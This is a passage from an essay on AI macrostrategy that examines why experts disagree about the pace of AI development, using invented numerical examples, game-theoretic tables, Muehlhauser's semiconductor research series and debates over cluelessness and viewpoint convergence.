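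Two people could agree on every number and still give opposite advice about when to build superintelligence. Suppose, using invented figures, that waiting ten years would lower the chance of catastrophe from 20% to 15%, but that a tenth of the people alive now would die in the meantime. Suppose also that if superintelligence arrived without catastrophe, everyone still alive would get another 400 years. If it arrives now, each person can expect 0.8 × 400 = 320 more years. If it arrives in ten years, each can expect about 0.9 × (10 + 0.85 × 400) = 315. Going ahead is slightly better for people alive now, but someone who also counts all future generations would care much more about the 5-point reduction in risk, and would wait.

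Bostrom told a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he wouldn't argue that the paper's moral stance is the correct one, but that it might be one component of a better view. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as an argument for accelerating AI, which he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Better forecasts might not bring him and a supporter of the paper closer to agreement.

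Questions about other people's reactions have a different problem, which is that agreement on an answer can help make it wrong. Companies and governments can read strategy papers and change what they do. If strategists agree that cybersecurity deserves more money because few people fund it, donors may fund it until the next dollar would do more good elsewhere. If Chinese officials learn that American strategists would slow down no matter what China does, they have less reason to offer anything in return.

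Even when a question has a factual answer, researchers may not get useful feedback in time. A company that makes something nobody wants soon finds out from its poor sales. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* (2026), co-written by Luc Brinkman, points out that an AI safety project can have users, citations and funding and still make things worse without anyone noticing.

The field may also look more stuck than it is. Chalmers mentions a popular explanation for the lack of agreement in philosophy, that people stop calling a question philosophical once they have a reliable way to answer it. Physics and psychology split off from philosophy. Something similar could be happening to AI macrostrategy as groups like METR measure what AI can do. Chalmers thinks this explains only part of the pattern in philosophy, because the new disciplines often left the biggest questions unanswered.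 Better measurements of AI may likewise leave people arguing about whether to slow its development.

### The case for seeking consensus

One reason to seek consensus anyway is that some measures work only if nearly everyone takes part. For example, a limit on training ever larger models achieves little if one leading developer ignores it. Maas also noted that a shared roadmap could help a community avoid disagreements and tensions over what to do.

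Consensus among experts might be enough if everyone else deferred to them. Chalmers allows that a community may collectively know something that only a few members have worked out, as long as the rest defer to those few. But people would have to agree on which experts to trust, and the two groups in the adversarial collaboration did not agree on that.

One objection to seeking consensus is that people can agree on an action without sharing reasons. *AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology*, for example, agree for different reasons on measures such as audits and whistleblower protection. A supporter of consensus can reply that these measures require fairly little sacrifice. A pause lasting years would require far more, and people who backed it for different reasons could start to disagree long before it ended.

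Shared reasons matter most for long and expensive measures. Unfortunately, these measures also give people the strongest incentive to deny an inconvenient premise.

### Several clear plans instead of one

Maas's alternative to consensus was a set of clear plans that don't undermine one another. Muehlhauser also thought a funder could act without consensus, but he expected clarity and consensus to go together to some extent. If he is right, a funder should question a plan's apparent clarity when most well-informed colleagues reject the plan.

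There is still a good argument for supporting many plans. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer* (2025), Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that any one person's work on AI safety might be only slightly more likely to help than to harm. Doubling all the work in the field would be a safer bet, because some of the errors would cancel out.

To see how this works, suppose each project has a 51% chance of doing good and a 49% chance of doing an equal amount of harm, independently of the others. The chance that the whole collection does more good than harm is then:

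| Number of projects | Chance of a good overall effect |
|---|---|
| 1 | 51% |
| 101 | 58% |
| 1,001 | 74% |
| 10,001 | 98% |

This is the same mathematics as in Condorcet's theorem, and it has the same weakness. If all 10,001 projects rely on one mistaken assumption, they may all do harm. A funder who wants to benefit from backing many projects therefore needs projects with different assumptions, which is easier to arrange in a field that hasn't reached consensus.

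However, a project isn't safe to include just because it is different. Suppose researchers fix all the safety problems a company can see in its new model, but problems nobody can see remain. The company might have held back a visibly flawed model but will now release this one. A funder could respond by favoring work that exposes hidden problems or helps with both kinds. That makes the collection safer, but the funder must then take a side on which problems are hidden and how serious they are.

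### Two groups that cancel each other out

Projects can also undo one another directly. Suppose two groups have $10 million each. One wants very capable AI to arrive later and the other wants it sooner, and either can spend its money to move the date by one month. Each values a month in its preferred direction at 1 and a month in the other direction at −1. Both value $10 million spent on outside tests of AI models at 0.6.

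| | "Sooner" group pushes | "Sooner" group funds tests |
|---|---|---|
| **"Later" group pushes** | Later: 0; Sooner: 0 | Later: 1.6; Sooner: −0.4 |
| **"Later" group funds tests** | Later: −0.4; Sooner: 1.6 | Later: 1.2; Sooner: 1.2 |

If both push, they spend $20 million without moving the date. If both fund tests, each gets 1.2 by its own standards, although neither has changed its mind about how fast AI should develop. Maas's strategic coherence could achieve this outcome without strategic consensus.

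But coherence won't necessarily arise by itself. Each group gains by pushing, whatever the other does, because 1.6 is more than 1.2 and 0 is more than −0.4. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The groups need an agreement and a way to check that the other side is keeping it, such as published lists of grants. They also need something else to fund that both value. If neither saw any value in tests, an agreement would only save them money.

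A donor who gives equally to both groups to diversify makes the same mistake alone. Unequal funding is also wasteful. If the "later" group has $20 million and the other group has $10 million, they spend $30 million in total to delay AI by a month. The "later" group could have achieved the same delay with $10 million if the other group had spent nothing.

Real campaigns rarely cancel each other out so exactly. They also inform voters, train staff and make enemies, so their combined effect could be better or worse than zero. But the basic problem does arise in AI. Karnofsky said that whatever someone tries to do about AI, "there's some coalition that's trying to do the exact opposite." He contrasted this with global health, where nearly everyone wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases.

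His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, gave the example of who should control AI. People who worry about misaligned AI usually want few projects under tight restrictions, while people who worry that someone will use AI to seize power want to spread access widely. Wiblin suggested preparing both kinds of policy, so governments could decide later which danger was greater. Karnofsky replied that giving a government an option isn't neutral, because nobody knows who will be in office or what they will do with it.

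### The eight semiconductor papers

Muehlhauser has described another way people might come to agree, through longer and more thorough research. He wrote that one-off papers and blog posts of under a hundred pages typically add little to strategic understanding because they can't be thorough enough to persuade people or support later work. He had learned more from projects that often took one to five years of full-time work.

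One example was a series of papers by Saif Khan on semiconductor supply chains (the companies and countries that produce advanced chips and the equipment for making them) and related policy options. After five papers, Muehlhauser still couldn't tell whether the work was making strategic progress. Around the eighth, about two years in, he could see that the series had covered most of the key premises and the possible reasons for rejecting them. He thought the papers together made a robust but still uncertain case for particular policies.

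Premise deniability may explain why this took so long. Suppose a case rests on eight premises, and each paper establishes one of them. Each reader doubts three of the eight, and all 56 possible sets of three doubts are equally common. A reader accepts the conclusion only when no doubts remain:

| Papers finished | Readers persuaded |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2% |
| 5 | 18% |
| 7 | 63% |
| 8 | 100% |

The fifth paper is as useful as the eighth, but a funder who surveyed readers after the fifth might conclude that the project had failed.

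One reader objected that Muehlhauser was describing how research normally works. Khan had published short papers along the way, so others could criticize them before he wrote a longer report. The reader asked why not encourage many people to write short papers and let the bigger picture emerge. Muehlhauser accepted that this can happen in principle, but said it almost never works when different authors try to build on one another's short papers. A single author or team remembers what it learned from the earlier papers, including much that never got written down.

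A more serious doubt is that the example may not generalize. It describes how one reader became convinced, not how a divided field came to agree. The subject also suited the method, because researchers can find out which companies make which machines. It is harder to find out whether export controls would slow a rival, but that question is still mostly factual. Delaney and colleagues found that whether a larger American lead would be good for the world depends on the kind of future one hopes for.

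Writing at length isn't enough to produce agreement either. Muehlhauser counted about 355,000 words in a set of reports on when transformative AI would arrive, and people still disagree about the timing. A funder who wants long projects to produce agreement should probably start with questions that someone could settle by collecting data and whose answers would most affect the larger disputes.

### If nobody knows whether an action helps

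The argument so far has assumed that people can tell roughly whether an action does more good than harm. Karnofsky thinks the odds that work on AI does more good than harm are worse than 51 to 49 when all its effects on the future are counted. Work that reduces the chance of an AI takeover can make a takeover by the wrong people more likely. A good safety researcher can also do harm just by annoying someone important.

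He still considers AI probably the most important problem to work on, because so much is at stake. If the possible benefit and harm are equally large, a 51% chance of benefit and a 49% chance of harm give an expected value of 2% of the stakes, which may be a lot. But advice based on those odds is fragile, because an adviser who lowers the chance of benefit by slightly more than one percentage point should reverse it. A field full of advisers whose estimates are this close to even could keep changing its advice for good reasons.

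Wiblin thought odds of 60 to 40 were more realistic for work such as improving security, judged by how things look in 20 to 50 years. Karnofsky agreed that a smaller scope makes such odds more reasonable. At 60 to 40, the expected value is 20% of the stakes, and the 60% estimate has to fall by more than 10 points before the advice reverses. Strategists could therefore make their recommendations more stable by agreeing to judge actions over a few decades, but they would then be ignoring later effects, which some of them care about most.

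Some people draw a more radical conclusion. *Cluelessness*, in this debate, means having no justified view about which of two actions has better consequences overall, however carefully one investigates. Chappell (2026), in *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness*, restates an argument for it by Anthony DiGiovanni, which goes roughly like this:

1. To prefer an action because of its consequences for everyone, we need some reason to expect that a far better reasoner would assign it a higher expected value.
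2. If we understand the possible consequences too coarsely, we have no such reason, and the actions are incomparable.
3. There are so many possibilities we haven't thought of that our understanding is always too coarse.
4. So we are never justified in preferring any action on these grounds.

"Incomparable" doesn't mean "equally good". Take the earlier campaign to slow AI in one country, with an expected value of 16p − 6, where p is the chance that other countries would follow. Suppose nothing justifies choosing any particular p between 30% and 60%. The campaign is then worth anywhere from −1.2 to 3.6, compared with 2 for outside tests, so neither option is better on every permissible estimate. If the two were exactly equal, adding 0.5 to the campaign would make it the better choice. Here its value would run from −0.7 to 4.1, and they would still be incomparable. (DiGiovanni's argument would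 treat the value of the tests as imprecise too.)

If he is right, researchers could still agree on forecasts and narrow their disputes, but they couldn't justify a stable recommendation by its total consequences. They would need other reasons to act, such as honesty or duties to particular people. *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk* reports that Jesse Clifton stepped down as head of the Center on Long-Term Risk in 2025 for reasons similar to Karnofsky's doubts.

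Chappell replies that a very difficult question may still have a reasonable answer. He is more confident that starting a nuclear war would be a bad bet than that all of DiGiovanni's premises are true. He also proposes a *value correlation* principle, under which actions with good visible effects are more likely to be good than bad in the long run. Saving a life, for example, will probably help more than it harms.

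One commenter asked Richard Chappell why we should trust his judgment over that of an "Anti-Richard" who thinks a nuclear war might leave humanity more peaceful and resilient. Chappell answered that any procedure for settling such disputes relies on some judgment that others could contest. We also can't prove to a determined skeptic that the future will resemble the past, but we reasonably believe it.

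Chappell seems right that the lack of a proof isn't enough reason to give up. But his principle gives less guidance where people in AI macrostrategy disagree most, because the visible effects conflict. Spreading access to AI might visibly reduce a would-be dictator's power and increase the number of people who could misuse AI. We can know that visible benefits tend to last and still not know which of these effects is larger.

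People who doubt all direct interventions sometimes recommend saving money and learning more instead. *Andreas Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness* raises the problem that this gives future decision-makers more power, which they might use badly. By contrast, *Why complete cluelessness is counterintuitive to me* questions whether these doubts should extend to learning, since learning is supposed to help us compare interventions. Learning more before committing may be one of the field's more stable recommendations, but it gives little help to a regulator who has to decide this month.

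### Is convergence a good thing?

Most people who complain about a lack of consensus assume that an ideal field would have one. Helton (2022), in *Viewpoint Convergence as a Philosophical Defect*, questions this assumption for philosophy. She imagines two very large, very long-lived communities of philosophers. In one, nearly everyone agrees on the central questions, such as what we can know and how we should live, and people argue only about details. In the other, people take every conceivable position, and any brief consensus collapses when a new generation arrives. Helton finds it obvious that something is wrong with the first community, but thinks the second might be flourishing.

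She has the same reaction to the first community when she imagines that its members formed their views freely, so the reaction probably doesn't come from suspecting that the community punishes dissent. It may not come from preferring what we are used to either, since many philosophers dislike their field's present disagreement. She asks readers who don't share her reaction why it is so hard to imagine a huge community reaching lasting agreement for good reasons with anything like today's methods. For example, when philosophers studying truth reflected more on what they were trying to do, some of them developed new positions, and the range of views widened.

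Helton concludes that either convergence is a sign that a philosophical community has gone wrong, or current methods are so crude that no amount of skill in using them could produce philosophical knowledge.

She limits the claim to some areas of philosophy and takes no position on science. It applies only partly to AI macrostrategy, because the field's questions about values resemble those of her two communities but its questions about chips and rivals' behavior don't. A government deciding whether to permit a new AI system also can't leave the question open for centuries, as philosophers can. Still, her argument is a reason to ask how a consensus arose before celebrating it.

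A field can agree completely on which approach to AI safety is most promising and still have good reason to work on several. Suppose researchers agree that one approach has a 60% chance of working, another 30% and a third 20%, that these chances are independent, and that a few teams are enough to find out whether an approach works. If every team works on the favorite, the field has a 60% chance of success. If some teams work on each, the chance is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.8, or about 78%. People may work harder on an approach they believe in, though, so some difference of opinion probably helps to sustain work on the alternatives.

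Settling a question early can also do harm if the answer is wrong. Karnofsky recalled charts from about a decade earlier that placed a chimpanzee, a "village idiot" and Einstein close together on a scale of intelligence, suggesting that AI would pass quickly through the human range. He thought events had proved this wrong. By October 2025, researchers had spent two and a half years studying AI that was capable enough to be worth studying but not to take over. A defender of the charts could reply that a few years is still fast. But if everyone had planned around the charts, fewer people might have prepared to learn from AI at this intermediate stage.

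### What to expect from each kind

*Changes of wording* are almost certain to continue, because AI keeps changing and researchers keep coining terms. We can't tell from these changes alone whether the field is learning. A new term helps if it stops people from confusing two things, as the terms "smooth" and "sharp" takeoff might.

A *narrowed dispute* is the most realistic goal for the field's large questions. Researchers can find out whether a particular safety result needed the newest models, or whether rivals matched a company's restraint, even if they can't agree on the ideal speed of AI development. Progress would probably be slow and uneven, since answering one question well enough to persuade people who doubt different premises may take years. When a dispute depends on values, researchers may only be able to narrow it to a clear statement of the choice.

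*Stable recommendations* are likely for measures that are useful in many futures and cost little, such as better security. Conditional advice can also last longer. "Stop deployment if an outside evaluator finds these abilities" can still apply after a surprising test result, while "deploy" or "don't deploy" may have to change. We should expect advice about the pace of AI to keep changing and people to keep disagreeing about it, because small differences in belief can reverse the advice and other actors respond to it. Groups that disagree about the pace can still aim for coherence by checking whether they are paying to undo each other's work.

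*Agreement on answers* is likely for narrow questions with good data, but unlikely to come in advance for questions such as whether a slowdown would make superintelligence safer. Eight weeks of argument in the adversarial collaboration brought the two groups only slightly closer. Events could eventually force much more agreement, but by then it might be too late to use the answer.
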